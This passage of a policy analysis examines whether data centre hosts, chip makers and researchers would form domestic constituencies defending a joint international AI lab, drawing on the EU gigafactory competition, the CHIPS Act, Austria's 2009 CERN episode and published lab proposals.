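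A programme may also be easier to cut before people have received its benefits. Much of the $421 billion in clean energy investment consisted of announced plans, and people rarely lobby Congress to protect jobs they haven't yet been hired for. In the same 2025 law, Congress took back the money in the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund that the government had not yet committed (Whitehouse, 2025, *Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund*). Courts likewise protected USAID's contractors for finished work but not for future work. But timing can't fully explain these cuts, because USAID had been paying contractors for decades and the collider already employed about 2,000 people.

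Small stakes in each place best explain why spending failed to save the collider. They do not explain the credits, because some districts had attracted billions of dollars, or HALO, because one company had a $1.9 billion contract. For those programmes, as for ITER, the problem was that recipients and their representatives had alternatives. Biofuel producers kept their own credit, Northrop Grumman could sell NASA equipment for the Moon's surface, and farm-state members tried to move food aid to a friendlier department. A foreign partner whose module fits only one station has far fewer alternatives.

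## Would computing sites win local support for a joint AI lab?

A joint AI lab would spend much of its money on data centres, buildings full of chips where developers train and run AI models. Many places are keen to host a data centre because it can serve almost any customer with enough computing to do, whereas a Gateway module fits only one space station. For the same reason, a host may lose little if its country leaves the project.

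### What a large site brings to a place

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is building a data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, a farming area of about 20,000 people. Microsoft is building two next to each other in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. When they announced the projects in 2024 and 2025, the companies and their host states gave these figures:

| Site | Investment | Construction jobs at the peak | Permanent jobs | Investment per permanent job |
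|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Louisiana | $10 billion | 5,000 | 500 | $20 million |
| Microsoft, Wisconsin | $7 billion | 3,000 | 800 | $9 million |

These figures are promises rather than counts of people at work, and Meta has since enlarged its project. Ordinary data centres employ far fewer people. In 2024 JLARC, the legislative audit commission in Virginia, the state with the most data centres, found that a typical building needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. Some of the builders come from elsewhere and leave when the work is done.

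A site therefore has the most domestic support before it starts running, much as a magnet maker has the most at stake in ITER before it delivers. But even the permanent jobs compare well with ITER's. By the earlier estimate, ITER contracts with American companies paid for roughly 400 jobs in an average year, spread over 46 states. Meta has promised more permanent jobs than that in one parish, where a representative would almost certainly notice them.

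Tax revenue can matter more than jobs. JLARC found that data centres supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in five Virginia localities where the industry is mature. A county that uses the money to hold down taxes on homes gives every homeowner a small stake in the industry. But states often give away some of the gain. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres cost the state $928 million in one year.

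A site also brings investment in the grid, though residents may not see this as a benefit. Louisiana's main electricity company is building three gas power plants to supply Meta. Meta signed a 15-year contract, but the plants should run for decades. Suppose a company spends €600 million on plants and lines for one data centre and recovers the cost evenly over 30 years. If the data centre leaves after 15 years, €300 million is still unpaid, ignoring interest, which is €600 per household if spread over 500,000 households.

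The last benefit is computing time. A joint lab could reserve some for universities and firms in the host country, which would give the lab supporters who use the machine every week. But most of the investment buys chips made elsewhere, so the sums in the table greatly overstate how much money reaches the host area.

### Europe's competition for gigafactories

The European Union's plan for AI "gigafactories" is the closest existing test of whether places want such sites. Each gigafactory is to have the equivalent of at least 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about three times as many as JUPITER, Europe's most powerful AI supercomputer so far. In April 2025 the European Commission and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and other European countries buy supercomputers together, asked who might want to build one. By June they had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites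 in 16 countries, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*.

The formal competition followed in July 2026, with places for up to seven projects. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide them into two sizes:

| | Medium (four projects) | Large (three projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
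| EU money in the second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

The EU can pay for at most 17% of a project's computing infrastructure, which includes chips, networks, cooling and software but not the building. One or more participating countries must contribute at least as much as the EU. Because of the 17% limit, a large project would need to spend about €5.9 billion on computing to receive the full €1 billion from the EU. That is more than the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC gives as the minimum cost of a whole gigafactory.

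Private consortia must raise the money, build the data centres and pay to run them, and the governments won't own the sites. The EU and the participating countries promise to buy computing time. They start paying only once the machine works, up to 18 months after the contract is signed, and then pay for five years. If a large project gets €200 million from the EU and €200 million from its host country, its operator can count on €80 million a year in public money and has to find other customers for the rest.

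The competition is therefore better evidence of how much places want a computing site than of whether they would support an organisation that several governments run together.

### Who pays when the site goes elsewhere

Eighteen countries signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly. Agence Europe's list includes France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain but not Austria, Belgium or the Netherlands. EuroHPC JU expects the sites to be in at least seven countries (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). If each of the seven projects had one site in a different country, 11 of the 18 signatories would have no site.

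A country without a site would owe no matching money. EuroHPC JU explained in guidance written before the call that a government's promise lapses if no project in its territory wins. The government may then buy computing time from a site abroad, but doesn't have to. The country still pays indirectly, because the EU's half comes from the common budget. A country that supplies 3% of that budget would pay about €30 million towards the first phase wherever the sites were.

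A host's matching money, by contrast, all goes to the site on its own soil. Even in a project that spans several countries, each government has to support only the part in its territory. In the formula from the 435-district example, h is close to 1 for this money if we count what goes to the site, although much of it then leaves the country to pay for chips.

Having each government pay for its own site resembles ESA's launcher trial, in which nearly every government paid for its own rocket. This arrangement avoids the complaint that a country is subsidising foreign industry, and it makes the scheme easy to join. But a government that pays only for its own site has not committed to anyone else's. If France pays for a French site and Poland for a Polish one, French support for the French site doesn't help Poland.

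The rules encourage some sharing. Evaluators can score a project higher on impact if it helps AI firms and researchers in several countries. If one country in a project has 40,000 chips and another has 10,000, the first gets four-fifths of the EU money and the second one-fifth.

### Nobody has won yet

By early December 2026 EuroHPC had not chosen any sites. The competition opened later than the originally planned date of February, and its deadlines then slipped too. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had arrived and that the Commission had extended the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The lack of bids by then is weak evidence of low interest, since companies often submit large bids in the last few days.

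In November, EuroHPC postponed the deadline for medium projects to 4 February 2027 so that countries could finish their budgets and "submit financial commitments", according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for large projects then moved to 30 December to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027.

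Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reported that France plans to contribute €100 million, enough to match the EU's first-phase money for one medium project. Spain is bidding for a large project through a consortium of the national government, the government of Catalonia, the bank Santander, the builder ACS, the telephone company Telefónica and the AI firm Multiverse Computing. If the bid wins, the site will start with powerful local supporters, although the builder and the bank would have much less at stake once it was built and the loans were repaid.

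Only €1 billion of the EU's planned €5 billion is committed. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. The budget negotiations will be a better test of loyalty than the bidding, because governments will know by then which countries have a site. If countries without a site still support the remaining €4 billion, hosting can't be their reason, but if only the hosts support it, the plan may not get enough votes.

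### How Vienna reacted

No applicant has formally lost, but Vienna, which had been a strong candidate, dropped out when the call appeared. *Aus für AI-Gigafactory in Wien* (Preusser, 2026) reported that Austria's chancellor, its innovation minister and Vienna's mayor had signed a letter of intent, and that Bratislava, Budapest and Ljubljana backed the city. Vienna wanted to feed waste heat from the chips into its district heating network, which would have benefited ordinary households.

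The deputy mayor, Barbara Novak, blamed the EU for changing the terms. In the city's statement, *Herr Nepp, Wien ist nicht Brüssel* (APA-OTS, 2026), she said the original model had offered a larger role for public co-ownership and local development, but the final call had turned it largely into a European purchasing group for computing time. She told Preusser that cities must not be "sent to the spectators' stand" when they provide the infrastructure.

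Novak also criticised the Austrian government for not joining the joint purchase. Opposition parties in Vienna blamed the city. The FPÖ (2026) called the outcome an embarrassment for the mayor, and the ÖVP (2026) accused the city of signing the letter without creating the conditions to win. (The chancellor, who signed the same letter, belongs to the ÖVP.)

Losing the site led a senior local politician to press her national government to join a European scheme, which is the kind of pressure a domestic constituency is supposed to apply. But this came after Austria had stayed out, and Novak had been criticising the scheme since May because it no longer offered what Vienna wanted. The city had wanted a data centre, and the European project was one way to get it. In November Vienna announced its own data centre strategy, with a €350 million project in Seestadt Aspern, according to Vindobona's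 *How Vienna Plans to Make the Data Center Boom More Environmentally Friendly?* (2026).

### Wanting a site is not loyalty

An expression of interest required little and committed no government to pay, so the 76 proposals of 2025 show that many companies and regions would like a site if someone else helps to fund it. Austria's government was willing to sign a letter of intent but not the purchasing agreement, which required it to pay.

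The Superconducting Super Collider had the same problem. About two dozen states competed with Texas to host it, but most House members from outside Texas later voted to cancel it. If Europe builds on seven of the 60 proposed sites, 53 places will have spent time planning for a site they didn't get. Some may support the scheme anyway because their firms want to use the machines. The European AI Forum (2026), which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, backs the gigafactories and asked for safeguards to ensure they reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. In countries without a site, companies like these could become a constituency for computing time, but they have no particular reason to prefer a joint machine to a national one or a cheap commercial one.

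A host would show loyalty by continuing to pay after the project became more expensive or a national alternative appeared. No gigafactory exists yet, so nobody could have observed this.

### Neighbours who don't want one

Olson's argument about concentrated gains and thinly spread costs fits a factory order well, but a data centre less well, because some of the harms are concentrated on the people next door. They lose farmland and may have to live with noise, new power lines and competition for water, so they have as much reason to organise as the firms that gain.

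By March 2025, local opposition had blocked or delayed American data centre projects worth $64 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks the disputes. Most of these projects were delayed, not blocked. A 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre near them and almost as many would oppose one.

Neighbouring towns can disagree about whether to accept data centres. Microsoft kept building in Mount Pleasant, but in October 2025 it dropped a plan for the next village, Caledonia, after residents objected. In Tucson, Arizona, where water is scarce, the city council unanimously rejected a large data centre in August 2025. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits.

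Rising electricity bills have made data centres an issue even for voters who don't live near one. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres featured heavily. In the midterm elections a year later, candidates of both parties campaigned on bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The news site Transformer judged that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Members of Congress may therefore have less to fear from the issue than county officials, who can often refuse a building permit.

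Europeans have objected to data centres too. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde in the Netherlands approved a Meta data centre on farmland. Three months later a local party that opposed it won the most seats in the municipal election. The national parliament also objected, and Meta then abandoned the plan that summer. In Ireland, which signed the gigafactory agreement, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024.

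Nearly all of these fights took place before construction. Once a data centre is running, the farmland is gone and the tax money is arriving, so its neighbours have less to gain from closing it. Opposition therefore mainly threatens a joint lab's chances of getting sites and its timetable. It doesn't show that a town with a working site would want its country to leave the lab.

### Would people accept a public site more readily?

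Some objections to data centres are about who owns them. Residents complain about tax breaks for rich companies and about officials who sign secrecy agreements before anyone knows who the customer is. A joint lab could publish its plans, pay for its own grid connection and give local hospitals and universities computing time. Vienna's government compared such infrastructure to water, energy and public transport, which cities already take responsibility for.

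Other objections would stay the same. A full-size gigafactory needs at least 120 to 150 megawatts for its computing equipment, whoever owns it, and a public one takes up as much land and makes as much noise as a private one. Europe's existing public supercomputers have caused little trouble, but they are far smaller. A lab working on advanced AI might also need fences, guards and more secrecy than a cloud company. Government control could reassure people who fear the technology itself, or it could alarm them further.

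Public ownership could also remove the strongest local benefit, which is property tax revenue. ESA and the ITER Organization are exempt from most direct taxes, as international organisations usually are. If a joint lab owned its data centre on the same terms, the host might receive no property tax and would have to negotiate a payment instead. The lab could avoid this by renting from a private company that pays tax, but residents might then see little difference between its data centre and any other.

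The gigafactories won't settle whether computing sites would win local support for a joint AI lab, because private consortia will own them and may sell much of their capacity to American technology companies. Public benefits such as cheap heat could plausibly win over some undecided residents, but are less likely to persuade people whose houses face the cooling fans.

### A site can find another tenant

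If a country left a joint AI lab, a cloud company might rent the data centre and hire the same technicians. Russia's ring-shaped magnet for ITER, by contrast, would have been useless to anyone else if Russia had left the project.

How hard a town fights withdrawal should depend on what it expects to happen to the site afterward. Suppose the site brings the town €20 million a year in wages and taxes and has ten years left to run. If it closed for good, the town would lose €200 million. If a new tenant took over after a year and brought in as much, the loss would be €20 million. If the site stood empty for three years and then brought in three-quarters as much, the loss would be €95 million.

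European demand for data centres is strong and comes mostly from a few companies. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites a Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65% of it by 2028. EuroHPC's rules already allow such companies to be "anchor customers" of a gigafactory. If a government stopped buying computing time, or bought less than it had promised, the operator could offer the unsold time to an existing customer. The government's researchers would be upset, but the people who run the site might keep their jobs.

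Mount Pleasant shows that a failed project can still leave a useful site. Wisconsin and local governments prepared the land for Foxconn, an electronics maker that promised 13,000 jobs in 2017 and later cut its plans to about 1,500. Microsoft began buying land there in 2023, attracted by the large site with power and water. But the recovery took years, and local taxpayers carried the debt in the meantime.

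Investors don't take a new tenant for granted either. In October 2025 Meta transferred most of the ownership of its Louisiana project to investment funds and agreed to rent the site back for an initial term of only four years. It also promised the investors a limited payment if it left within 16 years and the site had lost value. If AI companies cut their spending, many data centres could come onto the market at once, and remote ones built for a single customer would be the hardest to rent out.

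The building and its grid connection keep their value better than the chips. EuroHPC treats five years as the typical depreciation period for computing equipment. A host that inherited a site with old chips would need a tenant willing to buy new ones.

The host's government might even gain by leaving. ITER's members send their parts to France, but a country hosting a joint lab's data centre would have the chips on its own territory. It could withdraw and use them for a national programme, unless a contract and its partners' remaining leverage prevented it. The gigafactory rules address a milder version of this problem by requiring a public governance body to approve substantial changes to a site's ownership or purpose. That would protect the site's public role as long as the host accepted the body's authority.

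Countries should be easier to persuade to join if the site can easily be reused, since a government takes less risk in hosting something it could rent to someone else. Once the site is built, however, local people have less reason to care whether the joint lab stays, because another tenant could replace it. They would still defend the data centre, but a government could promise to keep it open and leave the lab anyway.

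## Would chip makers and staff defend a joint AI lab?

The companies that supply a data centre's chips and the researchers who work with them might care more than the host town about which organisation uses it.

### Where the money for chips goes

Accelerators, the chips that carry out most of the calculations, are the largest cost of an AI data centre. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. The brokerage Bernstein, quoted in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $35 billion. GPUs account for 39% of that, networking equipment for 13%, and electrical and mechanical systems for almost a third.

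Nvidia designs its GPUs but pays other companies to manufacture them. A factory called a foundry makes the chips using very specialised machines, and other companies supply the memory. Allianz Trade's *AI is rewiring global trade* (2026) lists Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands as the countries that dominate this work. By Bernstein's estimate, the manufacturers earn far less from a data centre than Nvidia does:

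| Recipient | Share of the data centre's cost | Main countries |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, as gross profit | 29% | United States |
| Foundries | 3–4% | Taiwan |
| Memory makers | 3–4% | South Korea, United States |
| Makers of chip-factory equipment | 3–4% | Netherlands, United States |

The memory makers' share has probably grown since then. The bank Morgan Stanley estimates that one rack of 72 new Nvidia GPUs costs $7.8 million, about a quarter of it for memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*. The manufacturer Foxconn expects a one-gigawatt site to hold up to 3,557 such racks and cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Together, the estimates imply about $14 billion for GPUs (30% of the total) and $7 billion for memory (15%). Some of the $7 billion is Nvidia's markup, but South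 Korea would still gain more from a joint lab's purchases than Bernstein's figures suggest.

France, Italy, Spain and Canada would receive almost none of the money for chips but could hope for some of the rest. Bernstein attributed 42% of the cost of each rack to physical infrastructure, such as power and cooling. If a host country bought all of that from its own firms, h (the share of its payment that comes back as contracts) would be 0.42. At that level, contracts spread over half of its districts would leave none of them better off on balance. The real figure would be lower, because only a few companies make the largest items. Germany's Siemens Energy, for example, is one of the main suppliers of turbines. A member that paid for computing and hosted no site might get nothing back.

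The United States, by contrast, would earn money from the lab without joining it. If the American government allowed the export, Nvidia could sell to a lab run by Europe, Japan and Canada as easily as to one that included the United States. Chip purchases therefore give American companies a reason to want the lab to exist, but little reason to care whether the United States joins.

### Would Nvidia miss one customer?

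Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, proposed a European lab with 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each combining two GPUs with an ordinary processor. The chips would fill about 5,600 racks. At Bernstein's prices, the data centres would cost $33 billion, including $13 billion for GPUs.

The lab's GPU order would be enormous for a public laboratory, but it would equal about eleven days of Nvidia's data centre sales, which were $107.6 billion in the three months to late October 2026. ORF America's *Behind the Billions* puts the combined 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720–745 billion. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) shows that the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion, and smaller cloud companies, industry and other customers bought the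 rest.

If a government left the lab and the lab cancelled some of its order, Nvidia could sell the chips to another customer, so it would have little reason to campaign against the withdrawal. Nvidia also has bigger political problems. Its forecast for the following quarter assumes no sales of data centre processors to China, and it would probably rather use its influence in Washington on export rules.

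If private demand fell, as investors feared in late 2026, each customer would become more valuable to chip makers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that five of the largest buyers were on track to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. They may therefore be unable to keep increasing their orders for long. Meanwhile, Nvidia has committed to $390 billion in future supplies, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier.

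Suppose the lab orders $5 billion of chips a year. Losing that order would cost Nvidia very little while other customers are waiting for chips. If nobody else wanted them, Nvidia would lose about $3.7 billion in gross profit at its current margin of 75%. But even if Nvidia's data centre sales fell by three-quarters, the lab would account for less than 5% of them.

A slump would matter more to some chip-making countries than to others. Allianz Trade found that AI goods make up 74% of Taiwan's exports and 32% of South Korea's, compared with 15% for the United States. A South Korean government with idle memory factories might well value a public customer that keeps buying. But a national AI programme in France or Japan would need the same memory as a joint lab, so the government would value it just as much.

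The same slump would give other members a reason to leave. Data centres with too few customers would rent out computing time cheaply, and a finance ministry could argue that its country was overpaying for its share in the joint lab. Chip makers would therefore lobby harder at a time when the project was more difficult to defend.

### Congress refused to repeal the CHIPS Act

American chip factories have already faced a political threat of this kind. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States, along with $11 billion for research. On 4 March 2025, President Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the law and use whatever was left to reduce debt.

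Trump's own party declined to repeal the CHIPS Act. The Hill's *GOP lawmakers balk at Trump’s call to repeal CHIPS Act* reported that Republicans thought the idea had no chance of passing. John Cornyn, a senator from Texas, where Samsung had an award of about $4.7 billion, said he didn't think repeal was likely. Trying to take back the money would also have angered Republicans whose states and districts had benefited, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump catches Senate GOP off-guard with call to end CHIPS Act*. NOTUS's *No One Is Jumping to Meet Trump’s Call* reported that a lobbyist for Intel saw no "groundswell" for repeal.

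Republican senators gave reasons besides the factories for keeping the law: chips were essential to national security, the government had already spent the money, and repeal didn't have the votes. Cornyn and Texas representative Michael McCaul had introduced the original bills for chip subsidies in June 2020, more than four years before any company received a final award. The Texas Tribune (2025) also reports that they called on Republicans to "reclaim rightful credit" for the law days into Trump's second term, before he asked for its repeal. The awards can't have created their support, although Texas already had a chip industry that wanted subsidies.

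The chip subsidies also did far better than the clean energy credits, even though both brought investment to Republican districts. The July 2025 law that cut the clean energy credits raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35%. Claudia Tenney, a New York Republican, had led more than 20 colleagues in asking for a larger credit (Office of Congresswoman Claudia Tenney, 2025). The increase was worth a lot because the credit has no upper limit and is the largest subsidy for almost every chip company, according to Transport Topics' *Chipmakers Win Bigger Tax Credit Under Bill Passed by Senate*.

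Local investment can't explain why Republicans treated the two industries so differently. Seventeen Republican senators and 24 Republican representatives had voted for the CHIPS Act, but none had voted for the clean energy law. Members who defended chip factories could also say they were protecting the country from its dependence on Asia, which fitted the party's aims. Defenders of wind and solar power had to ask party leaders for an exception.

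### Which parts of the law survived?

GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) together show what happened to each part:

| Part of the law | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Final awards for factories | No award publicly withdrawn or reduced; 49 projects at 24 companies |
| Preliminary agreements with 12 companies | Two had become final awards |
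| Tax credit | Raised from 25% to 35% |
| Research money, $11 billion | Awards worth $7.8 billion cancelled |

The government mostly didn't cut the awards for factories that were still planned or under construction, which suggests that finished factories didn't have much more protection. By April 2026 companies had completed 24 of the construction and production milestones in their contracts and were still working towards another 125. Leaving out Intel, which had an unusual deal, they had received about 22% of the money promised to them. Micron's total award grew by $275 million in 2025, although the company didn't begin work on its first factory in Clay, New York, until January 2026 and expects to open it in 2030.

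A signed contract seems to have mattered more than a finished building. Ten of the twelve companies with only preliminary agreements were still waiting for final awards in July 2026. To qualify for the tax credit, however, a project must start construction by the end of 2026. Bloomberg Tax's *Semiconductor Tax Credit Boost Only Helps Projects in Progress* (2025) pointed out that companies with no project under way would gain little from the increase in the credit. Thomson Reuters reported a bipartisan push to extend it.

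A signed contract did not save the National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities would have shared expensive equipment. Natcast, a non-profit, had signed agreements worth $7.4 billion to run the centre. It had registered 200 members and was planning sites in places including New York and Arizona. In August 2025 the Department of Commerce declared that Natcast had been created illegally and cancelled its award. Natcast laid off all its employees the following month. AIP reported that the centre's three planned research facilities lost their funding.

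Natcast is more like a joint AI lab than a chip factory is, because its members were going to share what it built. Its failure suggests that having many members does little to protect a project if each has put in little and can carry on without the shared facilities. Samsung, by comparison, planned to spend $37 billion on its Texas factories, about eight times its award. But the research centre was also newer than many of the factory projects, and the department may have objected to Natcast in particular, since it says it wants to run a replacement itself.

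Intel's deal shows that supporters can preserve a company's funding without saving the project it was meant for. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay out the rest of Intel's $7.9 billion factory award in return for shares in the company, and dropped the construction milestones Intel had not yet met. Earlier that year Intel had delayed its new Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, and in July it said it might cancel the factory if it couldn't find more customers.

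### How Austria stayed in CERN

Scientists can campaign in ways that would be awkward for a contractor. A company that attacks a minister in the newspapers risks losing its next order, and readers will suspect it only wants the money. Scientists have jobs to protect too, but they can also speak about students, discoveries and the country's reputation, and colleagues abroad will support them. They may also have fewer alternatives than a contractor. A magnet maker that loses an order from CERN can look for other customers, but physicists who use the Large Hadron Collider, the laboratory's main particle accelerator, have no equivalent machine elsewhere.

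On 7 May 2009 Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would leave CERN. Austria paid about €16 million a year, roughly 2% of CERN's budget. Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009) reported that the fee took up 70% of the country's money for international cooperation in the natural sciences. Hahn wanted to spend the money on research grants and five smaller international projects, including a telescope and an X-ray laser.

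Austrian physicists published open letters and started a petition, which more than 20,000 people signed within a week. Walter Kutschera, a retired professor of nuclear physics in Vienna, said this was about a hundred times the number of particle physicists in Austria. *Physicists collide with Austria over Cern pullout* (Corbyn, 2009) describes a letter to Hahn from 38 British academics at 24 institutions. More than 185 Austrians were working at CERN, according to *Hahn's False Move* (Spiegel and Ellmeier, 2009), and the protesters warned that young Austrians would lose their chance to train there.

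On 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, said ministers from his party would not vote to leave. Withdrawal needed the cabinet's unanimous approval, so his refusal ended the plan eleven days after Hahn had announced it.

The campaigners' task was easier because they needed to persuade only one of the two governing parties. Faymann led the Social Democrats, and Hahn belonged to the People's Party. The parties had been fighting over teachers' working hours and university fees, and Spiegel and Ellmeier suspected that the CERN announcement was part of this feud. Faymann may have been glad of a reason to overrule a minister from the rival party. The petition was addressed to parliament, which never had to vote.

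Staying also cost only about €2 a year per Austrian, and the Large Hadron Collider was due to start experiments that autumn. According to *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out* (Banks, 2009), Christian Fabjan, who directed Austria's Institute of High Energy Physics, thought the chancellor cared most about the country's standing as an international partner. CERN scientists were also helping Austria build a cancer treatment centre, which *Austrian Chancellor Overrules Science Minister* (TFW, 2009) mentioned as another possible reason for the reversal.

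Contracts might also have played a part. Austrian firms were running more than 30 CERN-funded projects. The insurer UNIQA provided health cover for CERN's employees, which brought in about €40 million a year, or 2.5 times Austria's annual contribution, according to the physicist Anton Rebhan. UNIQA had an obvious reason to lobby and may have done so privately, but physicists led the public campaign.

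The protest probably made Faymann's decision quicker and easier. It is less certain that he would have let Hahn go ahead with the withdrawal without it. The Swiss scientists shut out of EU research programmes in 2021 also protested loudly, but they waited years to be readmitted because of much larger disputes between their government and the EU. Scientists' protests seem most likely to succeed when the sum is small and no bigger dispute is involved. A joint AI lab would cost its members far more than €2 per person.

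### AI researchers have other places to go

Spiegel and Ellmeier put CERN's community in 2009 at more than 10,000 scientists and engineers, with links to 580 universities. Many were visitors who kept their jobs at home. Only 56 of the roughly 185 Austrians at CERN had fixed contracts there, and the other 70% or so worked on some other basis. Their universities also had a stake in Austria's membership and, being in Austria, could put pressure on the government.

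A joint AI lab would probably have fewer scientists per euro spent, because so much of the money would go on chips. Suppose it employed 1,000 researchers and recruited them in proportion to what each member paid. A country that paid 2.2% of the budget, as Austria did at CERN, would have 22 researchers. They might all come from two or three universities.

AI researchers also have less to lose. Fabjan warned that without CERN, particle physics in Austria would fade away within five to ten years. If a country left a joint AI lab, by contrast, its universities and companies would go on doing AI research. Someone who lost a post at the lab might soon find a better-paid one at a private company. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* notes that Switzerland's researchers have drawn Google, Microsoft and OpenAI there, so a Swiss scientist might not need to move abroad.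 People who can leave easily have less reason to spend months organising petitions.

The same companies could also hire away the lab's staff while it was running well. Reddel and Pataki cite a finding that 55% of top AI talent is in the United States and Britain, and they warn that a public project could lose the competition for skilled people. They propose appointing famous researchers to attract others, as the British and American AI safety institutes did. That may help the lab do good research, but a few famous scientists recruited from California would add little to its political support in Spain or Poland.

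Some researchers do need what the lab could offer, because university groups can't afford the computing that private companies have, and a company can stop them publishing their results. Hoos and Irgens, who lead CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, wrote that thousands of scientists and technologists have been calling for a "CERN for AI" for nearly ten years. If the lab gave these researchers computing time they couldn't get elsewhere, they would have as good a reason to defend it as physicists had to defend CERN. Their support would weaken if computing became cheap enough for universities to buy their own.

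### Sending researchers home again

Hoos and Irgens see it as one of CERN's strengths that people come from all over Europe for a time and then return to their own institutions. A joint AI lab could arrange this through secondment, in which a university or company lends the lab an employee and later takes them back.

Suppose a country has 40 places at the lab. If it fills them with permanent staff, it has 40 supporters after ten years, most of whom have lived abroad for a decade. If it instead sends 20 new people each year for two years at a time, after ten years 160 have come home and 40 are still at the lab. Even if half of those who returned have joined private companies and lost interest, 120 supporters remain, and 80 of them are working at home. Those 80 teach students, advise ministries and know which legislators to contact.

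Reserving training places for each member country could have a similar effect at a lower cost. A doctoral student at the lab has a supervisor and a university at home who would notice if the places disappeared. Countries with few senior AI researchers to lend could also take part this way.

But a government that wanted to leave could try to keep these places. Before Hahn's plan was dropped, his ministry said it hoped to keep sending doctoral students to CERN with scholarships, and to discuss the prospects of Austrians already working there. A joint AI lab that agreed to such an arrangement would help the government calm the people most likely to protest. Refusing would protect the lab's political support but would punish students for a decision they had no part in.

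Permanent staff may become devoted to the lab and lose touch with the country that sent them. If that country withdrew, a sensible director would try to keep its best researchers, who would have no personal reason to fight the withdrawal. Secondment avoids this because the home employer pays the salary and expects the person back. It also gives the home government more power over the lab, since a government that was underfunding the project could stop sending people.

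Rotation would be hardest to arrange for the most advanced work. A lab that trained powerful models might not want 20 people from each member to leave every year knowing how it did so, especially if private companies were waiting to hire them. Two years may also be too short to train someone and then get much useful work from them. Reddel and Pataki suggest several levels of security, with open research kept apart from sensitive projects. Most visitors would presumably work on the open research, so their universities would have more reason to defend it than the expensive models in the secure part of the lab.

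## How could a joint AI lab share out work so that support forms?

Nobody has yet set up a joint AI lab, so rules for sharing out its work exist only in proposals. These proposals deal mostly with who should vote and who should handle the models, and much less with whose firms should get the contracts.

### What the proposals offer members

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, gives the most detailed costing. It proposes spending €30–35 billion over three years on one research centre, or "talent hub", and one to five computing hubs. It rejects placing some of the machines in every member country, because chips exchange data constantly while they train a large model, and spreading them across a continent would slow the work too much. It also argues that political compromise has left Europe's AI projects too small,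 citing, among other examples, a language-model programme in which 16 countries share less than €100 million. Instead of contracts, members would get shares in the lab, on terms designed to help smaller countries, and the lab would earn money by selling access to its models.

CFG's later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), makes more room for national interests. It would keep sensitive research in a central team but give much of the rest to universities and institutes around Europe, partly so that more countries could receive money without moving the central site to a worse place. It doesn't guarantee anyone a share, because governments with influence over individual programmes "might favour projects benefiting their domestic industries". The founding members would come from the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus Britain, Switzerland and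 Canada. If all 33 countries joined, at least 27 would host neither the talent hub nor a computing hub.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty for an American-led project to build AI that could do almost any paid work more cheaply than people. Forethought, a research organisation, warns that the details are almost certainly wrong. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and eight other founders 15% between them, but those eight would host half of the computing. That looks like a far better return than ESA offers, although most of the money spent on those sites would go to chip makers. Countries that joined later would host nothing. Members could pay in kind, as in ITER, but the draft has no rule for dividing contracts among them. Instead, members would get a share of the profits and the right to buy the most advanced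 chips.

Other proposals ignore industrial return. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, leaves open who would profit from the lab's inventions. He does consider supporters in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, where he suggests releasing useful products and discoveries early, so that people get something before the most ambitious work is finished. He also expects Nvidia, energy companies and builders to take an interest. An essay from Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, discusses a lab's infrastructure, costs and governance, but not who would win its contracts. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, would put the largest training runs in one facility, so at most one country would have that site to defend.

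### Rules that other organisations use

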